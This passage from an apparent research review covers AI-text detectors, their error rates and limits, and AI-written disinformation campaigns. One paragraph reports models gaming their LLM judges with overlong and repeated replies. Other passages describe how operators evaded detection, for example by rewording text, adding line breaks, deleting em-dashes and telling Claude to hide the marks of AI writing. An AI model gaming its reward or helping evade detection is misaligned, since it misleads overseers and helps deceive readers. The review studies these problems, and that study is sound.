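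A measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Across ordinary generators, a classifier's accuracy may track quality because flaws such as incoherence make text both worse and easier to detect. But an optimiser keeps any change that improves the score, and the easiest change may leave the incoherence in place. People can also optimise or reword machine text so that detectors flag it less often. Anand and colleagues lowered detection rates for most of 11 assistant models, and in their qualitative analysis the text remained relevant and coherent. When detection rates fall this far without a matching change in the writing, they can't reliably indicate its quality.

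The clearest test comes from code, where quality is easy to check. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs in Python programs while a discriminator learned to tell its fixes from human ones. When they rewarded the model only for passing as human, it made small edits, as human programmers do, but its share of working fixes did not improve. When they rewarded it only for passing the programs' tests, it fixed more bugs but tended to rewrite the code from scratch. Multiplying the two rewards raised the share of working fixes from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

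The results were similar for short stories. The discriminator alone kept the stories human-like but did little to improve their quality. Combined with a second model that judged quality, it raised the share of comparisons the stories won against human-written ones from 2% to 22%. GPT-5.5 judged those comparisons, so they measure a language model's preferences rather than readers'. In both tasks, the discriminator was useful as a check on style when another signal measured quality.

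Training a model to seem human may make people more likely to judge it human. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) built a human-likeness score from transcripts of Turing tests and trained models to raise it. In 326 comparisons, people chatted with two models at a time and chose the one that seemed more human. The trained version of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, won 61.8% of its comparisons, and the untrained version won 53.6%. With only about 200 comparisons for each, the 8-point gap is suggestive but could partly be luck. The training caused no systematic drop on two tests of emotional intelligence, but participants judged only human-likeness, so we don't know whether they would have liked the trained model better.

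Optimising for the HAL score could also go wrong. The score is a weighted sum of 16 traits, and the weights reflect what separated people from machines in one set of conversations. Signs of impatience raise the score, which makes sense for simulating a tired patient but not for a helpline. "Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing" has a negative weight, perhaps because it overlaps with other traits in the list. The score sorts transcripts reasonably well, with 77% accuracy, but a model trained to maximise it would be rewarded for unnatural phrasing.

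This kind of exploitation happens in practice. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to score well with a small language model as judge began to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns word for word and offer several alternative lines at once. When the researchers added a reward for suitable length, the models found other tricks. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge not used in training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw the same pattern with a program that predicts people's preferences. As training in counselling and creative writing went on, the scores from that program kept rising, while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell.

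One remedy is to keep retraining the classifier. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) recommends doing this after every update to the generator, so that the classifier can learn to detect any new patterns in the generated text. Its accuracy then remains a valid measure of how close that text is to human text. The bug-fixing experiment, in which Damani and colleagues retrained their discriminator throughout, shows that accuracy still doesn't measure quality.

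Writers respond to detectors too. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a writer who decides how much of the work to give to a language model, knowing that a detector penalises one trait of the result. Suppose quality is the strength of the arguments minus the number of stylistic quirks. The writer working alone produces arguments worth 4 and no quirks, for a quality of 4. The language model produces arguments worth 8 and 2 quirks, for a quality of 6, so without a detector the writer uses it for everything. If a detector penalises any text with more than one quirk, and removing quirks by hand takes too long, the writer's best option is to do half the work personally. This gives arguments worth 6 and one quirk, for a quality of 5. The detector has halved the number of quirks, which were a real flaw, but quality has fallen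 from 6 to 5 because the arguments are weaker.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions some writers will end up in this position. Others will use the language model more than before. If they have to clean up their own quirks anyway, they may as well let the model do more of the writing and clean up the result. But introducing a detector never increases the trait it looks for.

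They also looked for this pattern in computer-science abstracts on the preprint site arXiv, sampling 3,000 for each month from 2013 to 2025. For each of nine overlapping three-year windows, they listed the 100 words whose frequency changed the most. Many more style words, as opposed to topic words, rose and then fell in frequency in the window from 2022 to 2025 than in any earlier one. Authors may have learned to avoid words that readers associate with AI, or newer language models may use those words less. Jagadeesan and colleagues make no claim about the cause, and they did not measure whether the abstracts improved.

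## Detectors on text outside the test set

Someone who evaluates a generator with a classifier controls the test. Half the texts are machine-written, the human texts cover the same topics, and the evaluator knows which generator was used and has thousands of labelled samples for training. A social network or newsroom has no such samples and doesn't know how much of its incoming text is machine-written, which model wrote it or what the next text will be about, so it usually relies on a detector that someone else built. A generator's discrimination accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often people will detect its text in practice.

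### Base rates

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, with a detector that catches 98% of machine posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. On a balanced test set this detector is 98.5% accurate. On the platform it flags 98 machine posts and 99 human ones, so about half of its flags are wrong.

The detector works exactly as it did in the test, but human posts now outnumber machine posts 99 to 1. The share of machine-written texts in the stream is the base rate, π. If a detector catches a share t of machine texts and flags a share f of human ones, the share of its flags that are right is

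πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

| Base rate | Machine posts found, out of 10,000 posts | Human posts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 980 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 98 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

At a base rate of 1%, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.11% for 90% of its flags to be correct. False flags also distort estimates of how common machine text is. The platform flags 197 posts, about 2% of the total, which is twice the true share of machine-written posts. Subtracting the false-positive rate f from the flagged share and dividing by t − f, where t is the true-positive rate, corrects the estimate, but only if someone has measured both rates on that platform's own posts.

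The share of texts that are machine-written can change quickly, and this changes how often a detector's flags are wrong. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The essays from 2020 to 2022 are almost certainly human, because the last deadline in that period fell one day after ChatGPT's release. At its strictest setting, GPTZero flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of those essays, then 9.0% of essays in 2023 and 29.4% in 2025. If its error rate stayed the same, at most about 3% of its flags were false in 2023 and under 1% in 2025. If only one essay in a thousand had been machine-written, at least half of its flags would have been false.

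A person's risk of a false flag also grows with each text checked. Applicants wrote five essays each, and GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.5% to 1.4% of the pre-ChatGPT applicants. Pangram did slightly better when only its "AI" label counted. When its "mixed" label also counted, it flagged 1.4% to 2.8% of essays and 6.3% to 11.9% of applicants. A student whose 40 assignments go through a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

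### How accurate the best detectors are now

The best detectors now seem to meet the 0.11% requirement on ordinary English prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram on 9,687 human documents from public datasets. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested it on 5,000 abstracts from a scientific journal, all published before 2019. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from the RAID benchmark. The last column gives the highest true error rate compatible with each result at the 95% level.

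| Test | Human texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0 | 0.04% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 1 | 0.11% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.8% |

The smallest test shows very little, even though the detector flagged none of its 200 human texts. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have a 13% chance of flagging none of 200.

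In the study by Desai and colleagues, Pangram caught 96.7% of 16,149 fully machine-written documents. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model working only from a written instruction, caught 97.3% and flagged one of the 9,687 human documents. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. Because language models may have seen these public datasets in training, the team also collected news articles published after the models' release. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram considered human. Nobody knows who wrote those articles, so either detector could be wrong about the flagged ones.

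Other detectors are less accurate than Pangram. Anand and colleagues compared seven detectors at their standard cut-offs on human text and text from eight assistant models. Pangram's accuracy was 0.982, GPTZero's was 0.909, the open detector ImBD and the commercial Originality.ai each had 0.897, Fast-DetectGPT had 0.875 and Binoculars had 0.815. On scientific abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero both had an accuracy of only 0.60. That figure probably rests on very few texts, because the published averages are consistent only if the abstracts came from just one of the eight models. The test also left out base models, whose text Pangram rarely flags.

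Outside a test set, researchers don't know which texts are machine-written, so they can only compare one detector with another. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero gave the same label to 98% of the human group but only 78% of the AI group. Pangram may have mislabelled some human writing as AI, or GPTZero may have missed some machine text, and the comparison cannot show which.

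### New generators

Companies replace their models every few months, so people often run detectors on text from models that did not exist when the detectors were trained. To measure the effect, Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between 2023 and 2026, to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained classifiers on the output of various combinations of versions and set each classifier's cut-off to flag 1% of human abstracts.

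Classifiers trained on the same model version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. When a new version comes out, though, only older ones are available for training. Classifiers trained on a company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, although the share caught for Llama 4, Meta's previous version in the study, was 99.2%. Classifiers can also miss text from older versions. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

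Muse-Glimmer's rewrites are easy to tell from human abstracts, so the fall in detection from 99.2% to 3.8% does not show that Meta's models had suddenly learned to write like scientists. Classifiers for the other 22 versions, run side by side, missed 17.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and adding a classifier trained on that model's own text cut the figure to 1.4%. The main change was in vocabulary. Across all pairs of versions, the more their word frequencies differed, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85.

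Retraining on all 23 versions does not fully solve the problem. When all 23 classifiers ran together and any one could flag an abstract, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 21%. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram, which had flagged one human abstract in 5,000, also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A detector's false-positive rate can therefore stay low while its ability to catch machine text falls sharply, and a test on human text alone would not reveal the drop.

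### New topics

Changing the topic can have the opposite effect, making a detector label human writing as machine-generated. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *MAGE*. They gathered human texts from ten sources, including Reddit arguments, restaurant reviews and scientific writing, and had 27 language models write counterparts. They trained classifiers with one source or one family of models left out, then tested them on the omitted texts. The table shows their best classifier's accuracy on each kind of text.

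| Test texts | Human texts recognised | Machine texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources and models | 83% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar family of models | 83% | 90% |
| Unfamiliar source | 38% | 99% |

On text from an unfamiliar source, the classifier labeled 62% of human texts as machine-written. Its AUROC was still 0.93, so the main problem was where the cut-off was set. Adding 0.1% of the available text from the new source fixed most of the problem. A university or newspaper could do this with its own archives, as Isley and colleagues did when they checked detectors on old admissions essays.

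Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, studied what such classifiers learn. They described each text by 30 measurable features, such as sentence length and the number of grammatical mistakes, and trained four standard classifiers on two public datasets. PAN contains essays, news and fiction. COLING is larger and more varied, and includes student essays, peer reviews and scientific papers. The researchers scored the classifiers from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written.

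The four classifiers trained on PAN scored between 95 and 97 on PAN, but only between 67 and 77 on COLING. The drop is worse than it looks, because a rule that flags every text would score 77 on the COLING texts that the researchers analysed, about 63% of which are machine-written. The best classifier trained on COLING scored 80 on its own dataset, but in an analysis of 10,000 test texts, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human-written ones.

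Some of the drop in performance between datasets may come from how the features were calculated. The most important feature on PAN was part-of-speech variety, which the paper defines as an entropy. Its average is about 2 on PAN and 12 on COLING. An entropy over even 50 grammatical categories cannot exceed 6 bits, so the researchers seem to have calculated the feature differently for the two datasets.

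The best classifier from each dataset was also tested on text from models newer than either dataset. The PAN classifier missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts and 0.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The COLING classifier missed 3% of GPT-5.2's and 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Which model seems to write more like a human therefore depends on the classifier.

### Spurious cues

Two datasets can differ in ways unrelated to who wrote the texts, and a classifier will use any difference that helps it sort the training examples. Pudasaini and colleagues looked for such cues with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushed a prediction up or down. For COLING, the most influential feature was the number of paragraphs. The human texts that the classifier labelled correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while the machine texts it labelled correctly and the human texts it mislabelled had a median of one. The classifier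 had apparently learned to treat text without paragraph breaks as machine-written.

Line breaks often depend on how someone collected or pasted a text. This classifier would rate a person's writing as more machine-like if a comment form stripped out the line breaks, and a generator could probably lower its detection rate by adding them, without changing a word. High accuracy based on such a cue is not evidence about the quality of the writing.

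The second most influential feature was the compression ratio, a text's size after gzip compression divided by its original size. Repetitive text shrinks more, so the ratio is a reasonable sign of monotony. But a very short text has little repetition for gzip to remove, so the ratio also depends on length.

Stronger detectors also use spurious cues, but may depend on them less. Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose models to explain their verdicts. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text meant it predated language models. It sometimes made the same argument about texts that a person had planned and a model had written or polished, and in those cases its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, Opus 5.5 and two other leading models each changed at most four verdicts about who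 had written the prose, no more than when they judged the same text twice. Opus 5.5 seems to have cited dates mostly to justify verdicts it would have reached anyway.

### Short texts and shared writing

Most social media posts are far shorter than the texts in these tests. If the platform's 10,000 posts were 10 tokens long and Binoculars performed as it did in the length experiment described earlier, with a cut-off meant to flag 5% of human texts, it would flag 10 or 11 machine posts and 495 human ones. Only about one flagged post in fifty would be machine-written. At 200 tokens, about one in nine would be. Trained classifiers do better, but they need samples from the generators in use. In Pudasaini and colleagues' data, wrongly flagged human texts were most often 34 words long. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, recommends at least 300 words.

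The two-way test also assumes that either a person or a model wrote the whole text. Many people write a draft and ask a model to tidy it, and detectors often flag the edited version but not the draft. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), models made extremely minor edits to human texts. After edits by Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, Pangram flagged 43% of the texts and GPTZero flagged 65%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found a similar effect with scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither detector flagged any of the originals, but after light AI edits Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%.

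Whether these flags are errors depends on the rule the detector is supposed to enforce. A flag on a polished abstract is correct if the journal bans all use of AI, but wrong if the journal permits polishing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five detectors on peer reviews and concluded that all of them flagged too many reviews that people had written and only polished with AI.

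Specialists disagree on how to label text that a model has edited. Desai and colleagues counted any such text as AI prose, and in the lightest case a typical edit changed 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. The researchers left Pangram's results on edited text out of the comparison because the two definitions give different labels for the same document.

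### False accusations

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from a 2023 experiment described in Liang (2025), *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. Liang and his colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 20%, and at least one flagged 98%. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The unanimously flagged essays used more predictable words than the others, which suggests that the students' limited vocabulary led to the errors, because language models also favor likely words.

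The sample was small, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as in native language. Later tests of commercial detectors have not found the same problem. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Desai and colleagues used datasets that include 657 essays by English learners. Pangram flagged none of the human documents in their test, which appear to include these essays. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded to the 2023 result by reporting that its own detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts below its 300-word minimum.

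Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing firm where one of the researchers works. On manuscripts from before 2023, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, 93% for an early RoBERTa detector and 100% for a detector that uses only each word's rank in a language model's predictions. The study has no native speakers for comparison, so it cannot show that these detectors are biased against non-native speakers, but it does show that some are useless for this kind of writing.

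Having a human editor correct the English raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of the detector released with MAGE from 17% to 8%. The author and the argument stayed the same, so the scores changed because of style.

Some of these errors come from badly chosen cut-offs. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that GLTR, an early detector based on word predictability, flagged 99.3% of the human texts in RAID as machine-written with a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.05% with a cut-off of 0.95. But a stricter cut-off also lets more machine text through. When Nakajima and Mizuno set four ready-made detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, to flag 1% of human abstracts, each missed more than two thirds of the rewrites by every model version.

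There are no good measurements yet for some groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports that people and detectors may both mistake autistic writing for machine text, but the evidence so far is anecdotal. The paper also points out that a false flag is hard to contest because most AI detectors return only a label and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker shows the supposedly copied passage, which the accused can compare with their own.

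## Synthetic text in disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. People who try to detect machine-written disinformation face the same problems as other users of detectors, such as short texts and unfamiliar generators, but they also face an opponent who is trying to avoid detection. Zellers and colleagues built Grover to study this opponent.

### The adversary and the verifier

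Zellers and colleagues describe a game between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary generates false news stories to earn advertising money from clicks or to spread a political message, and the stories must look real to both readers and the verifier. The verifier, which could be a social network, sorts stories into real and fake. It has unlimited real news but few fake stories from any one adversary. It collects fake stories mainly by blocking an account and keeping what the account posted, so it has little to learn from when an adversary opens a new account.

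The 73% and 92% accuracies reported earlier come from a version of this game that favors the verifier by giving it 5,000 of the adversary's articles. When it had only a few hundred, articles from a weaker Grover made up the rest. A verifier facing a private model would have no such substitute. Zellers and colleagues estimated that building Grover had cost about $35,000, which many adversaries could afford. They therefore argued for releasing strong generators, so that defenders could produce their own training examples.

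The Grover tests counted every machine-written article as fake and every human-written one as real. A discriminator could therefore do well at detecting "fake news" by recognising Grover's style, without checking whether the articles were true.

### Propaganda rewritten by Grover

Zellers and colleagues also had readers rate Grover's writing. They took the headline, date, authors and website of articles from known propaganda sites and used Grover to generate a matching article, then a new headline. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, three workers rated each of 100 Grover-written propaganda articles, 100 of the human-written originals, 100 ordinary news articles written by humans, and 100 written by Grover.

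The average trustworthiness of the propaganda rose from 2.19 to 2.42 on a scale from 1 to 3 when Grover rewrote it, a statistically significant difference. Grover's ordinary news scored below the human originals, so it did not write better than humans in general. It was trained on 5,000 news sites, and it probably made crude propaganda sound like ordinary journalism.

Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a question about style. A rater could answer yes without believing the story. Grover's articles might also have seemed more trustworthy because they ignored the propaganda headlines and were blander. To check, the team asked raters how well each article fitted its headline. The human propaganda scored 2.85 out of 3 and Grover's scored 2.64, so Grover mostly kept to the subject, though a small drift might explain part of the gain in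 trust.

### Authorship, truth and persuasion

A discriminator estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is true or persuasive. Zellers and colleagues noted that their data included truthful machine-written news from sites that fill in templates, and that people were writing most online disinformation in 2019.

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a discriminator that recognises machine text can also tell whether that text is false. Earlier researchers had found that people's style changes when they lie, and classifiers can learn those changes. Schuster and colleagues expected no such change from a language model, which produces text in the same way whatever its user intends.

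In one study's scenario, an honest writer and a dishonest writer use the same writing assistant. The assistant, Grover, read a CNN article and a question about it and generated a one-sentence answer. The researchers discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. The honest writer would keep the true answers and the dishonest writer the false ones. The researchers fine-tuned the largest Grover discriminator to distinguish articles with true answers from those with false ones.

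Another experiment reversed the meaning of statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or deleting "not" or "no", using GPT-2 to find plausible spots. In one article, a senator's "It's federal law" became "It's not federal law". The table shows the discriminator's accuracy on these tasks and on ordinary machine-text detection.

| What the discriminator had to separate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
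| Human articles, and human articles that GPT-2 had extended by about 1% | 95% |
| Answers copied from the human article, and answers by Grover | 83% |
| True answers by Grover, and false answers by Grover | 71% |
| Original articles, and articles with ten negations changed | 65% |
| Original articles, and articles with two negations changed | 53% |

The discriminator could detect a single machine-written sentence at the end of a long human-written article, but it was much worse at telling whether such a sentence was true. Its 71% accuracy at judging truth was inflated by differences in answer length. An answer counted as false if any part of it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier given only the length was right 56% of the time. On answers of up to ten words, the discriminator's accuracy fell to 62%.

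Two volunteers also tried the true-or-false task on about 100 examples. One worked from the text alone and had an F1 score of 0.68, slightly below the discriminator's 0.71. The other could look things up and scored 0.84. With one person in each condition, the gap may partly reflect differences between the volunteers, but outside facts would plausibly help. Current language models store far more facts than Grover did and would probably do better too, but they would do so by checking claims, because the writing style would still reveal little.

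People recognised only 59% of the altered articles with two changed negations. When the team examined the misses, the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them, so some were not really mistakes.

As honest use of language models spreads, machine authorship becomes a weaker sign of disinformation, even if the detector makes no errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are disinformation and machines wrote 80 of those. If machines also wrote 1% of the 9,900 honest articles, a perfect detector flags 179 articles, and 45% of them are disinformation. If machines wrote 30% of the honest articles, it flags 3,050, and under 3% are disinformation.

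### What readers notice

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, asked people about authorship and truth separately. The 504 participants made 2,438 judgements of news fragments, most of which were written by language models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. For each fragment, participants moved one slider between "human" and "machine" and another between "real" and "fake". An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of the midpoint. The table covers only machine-written fragments.

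| Machine-written fragments | Correct about who wrote it | Correct about whether it was true |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| False | 58.6% | 75.1% |

Participants were better at judging truth than authorship. Since a machine wrote every fragment in the table, the middle column shows how often people answered "machine". They gave that answer more often for false stories, which suggests they took signs of falsehood as signs of machine authorship. A propagandist could exploit this habit by publishing accurate AI-written stories to build trust before adding false ones. Loth and colleagues also raise this possibility.

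Almost all the judgements (about 97%) concerned machine text, as in *Can Humans Tell?* by the same researchers. The study therefore cannot show whether people would suspect a machine just as often when reading human text. The models are also older than those in use now, and nobody ran a detector on the same fragments.

Accuracy on false stories fell from 71.2% over a participant's first ten judgements to 60.9% for the 21st to 30th, while accuracy on authorship stayed at about 56%. If reading many stories tires people, a campaign could benefit from flooding them with material even if no single story is convincing. But the average participant made fewer than five judgements, so only a small minority reached the 21st, and they may have differed from the rest. Loth and colleagues call the result exploratory.

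### DC Weekly

The site DC Weekly used invented journalists to pose as an American news outlet. It was part of a Russian influence operation that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site had published and studied 22,889 articles from the eight months before the exposure.

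Until 20 September 2023, the site copied stories word for word from other outlets, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that date, web searches found no matches for its wording, but its stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as articles published elsewhere on the same day. Some also included text that the operators had forgotten to delete. One article included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and others ended with notes such as a reminder that the article was critical of American support for Ukraine. Wack and colleagues used the change in copying and this leftover text to date the switch to AI. They don't mention using a machine-text detector.

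After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI, and covered a wider range of subjects. The operators also had the model score stories from other outlets, apparently to help choose which ones to rewrite. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time.

Wack and colleagues then tested whether DC Weekly's AI-assisted articles persuaded people. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the site's switch to AI and ten from after, and showed them to 880 American adults, who said how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. Those from before the switch persuaded slightly more people, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible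 in both periods. This fits the conclusion of an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, whose method the study largely followed. For DC Weekly, then, AI mainly increased the number of articles. With only ten articles from each period, however, the study could easily have missed a modest change in persuasiveness.

Most of the AI-written stories were slanted versions of real news. They were probably meant mainly to make the site look like a genuine newspaper, so that readers would trust the false stories the operation planted there. One false story, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. A detector could have identified the rewritten news as machine text, but that would not have shown whether the yacht story was true.

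### Campaigns that AI companies found

Propagandists use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies now publish accounts of the operations they shut down. They can see what a customer's account generated and search the internet for the same words. An exact match identifies the author without a statistical test of style.

The first two cases in the table below come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the next two from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the fifth from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and the last from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The final column gives the companies' ratings on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity confined to one platform, to 6. A rating of 4 means the material reached mainstream media.

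| Operation | What the model wrote | Evidence that exposed it or linked its parts | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", Argentina | Short news articles and comments | Matches with text from ChatGPT accounts; "Argentinian" Facebook Pages run from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay | 4 |
| "No Bell", sub-Saharan Africa | Long articles and posts | A lead from Meta; an author unknown at the university that had supposedly given him a PhD | 4 |
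| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | Scripts, briefings and posts | A tip from investigators who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation | 4 |
| LKM Company, about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Shared web hosting; almost identical articles on several sites within three minutes | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Posts promoting the institute's website | Matches with text from ChatGPT accounts, which led to the website | 3 |
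| "Tech and Tariffs", United States | Comments and cartoons | Accounts that dated from the same months, reposted one another and quoted the same post within hours | 1 |

None of this evidence comes from a machine-text detector. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how the company generally looks for patterns in what an operator does instead of judging single exchanges with a model. Anthropic uses automated systems to spot suspicious accounts, but these look for signs that a user is planning a campaign, not for AI text on the open web.

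The wording of a post had little to do with how many people saw it. In another Russian operation, a ChatGPT user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Anthropic reported that the operations it found reached the most real people when state media carried their material, including on FM radio and television.

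### When discriminators fail

Propaganda written with a model can be found even if no discriminator can tell the model's text from human writing. The page locations, hosting records and posting times in the table do not depend on writing style, so they would have been just as useful if the text had been perfect. OpenAI also found five accounts on the social network Bluesky that appeared to impersonate the same Chinese dissident, all created on 5 December 2024. Even if one in twenty Bluesky accounts had been created that day, five unrelated accounts would all date from then only about once in 3 million cases. The shared date suggests that the accounts belong together, though it does not reveal who created them.

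Repeated messages also expose campaigns, although AI makes the repetition harder to detect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts post the same message because people tend to believe a claim more when they have seen it before. A simple text search finds such copies, but a language model can word each one differently. Investigators then have to match other features, such as the facts, quotations and pictures that Wack and colleagues used. They can also pool an account's posts, as in the earlier example of a suspected Twitter bot.

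One case suggests that a company can find campaigns even when it did not make the model. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The campaign seems to have gone ahead without it, and the user's wider operations relied partly on locally run Chinese models. OpenAI traced the campaign through a hashtag, the accounts' creation dates, and the accounts' earlier attacks on other targets. By the user's own account, social media platforms had already removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. But OpenAI knew which hashtag to look for only because the user had asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report.

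These successes don't show what share of campaigns investigators find, because company reports include only the campaigns that were found. Operators are also adapting. A platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, which Anthropic shut down, ran about a thousand fake accounts, had them behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their internet addresses. Most of the text in the table also came from ChatGPT and Claude, assistant models whose writing good detectors usually recognise. The cases therefore show that investigators can find campaigns without a detector, but not how well they would do against a generator that no classifier can catch.

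When detection accuracy is low, the text itself is a less reliable clue to whether a machine wrote it. This matters most when there are few other clues, as with a single post from a new account or an article a stranger submits to a newspaper. Even then, the editor can check the source. The named author in the "No Bell" case, "Dr Manuel Godsin", had his byline on 53 online articles, but a search of Norwegian university records found no trace of him.

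### When discriminators succeed

Propaganda can still be a risk even if a discriminator can recognise it, because readers normally see a story without running a detector. Readers in Wack and colleagues' experiment were persuaded by DC Weekly's AI-written articles, and listeners to Radio Lengo Songo had no text to check. The workers who trusted Grover's propaganda more than the original had no discriminator either.

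Zellers and colleagues proposed that platforms scan news articles with a detector when someone uploads them, as YouTube scans videos, and that people review the results because the detector might flag real news. This would protect readers who never run a detector themselves, but only on platforms that adopt it and act on the flags before the story spreads. It would not cover a website such as DC Weekly.

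The operators also try to remove signs that AI wrote their text. In the "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" cases, someone deleted the em-dashes from ChatGPT's text before publication, once leaving garbled sentences. Several operators that Anthropic caught told Claude to avoid the usual marks of automated writing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how well this worked against detectors.

Even a perfect detector would miss deceptive material written by people. The International Burke Institute claimed to be an Israeli community of experts, and its site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among them. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Many of the originals were genuine research. A detector would probably have labelled most of the articles human, and a fact-checker might have found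 little wrong with them. The institute deceived readers about who was publishing the articles and why, and also through its "sovereignty index", which presented Russia favourably. OpenAI found the site through machine-written posts promoting it, so the operators' use of AI helped to expose them.

Most of these campaigns reached few people. Anthropic found that most of the content it identified drew little or no genuine engagement, and the same was true of "Tech and Tariffs". This is somewhat reassuring about present-day campaigns, but the low engagement has more to do with the operators' lack of an audience than with detectors.

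### Rules on marking AI text

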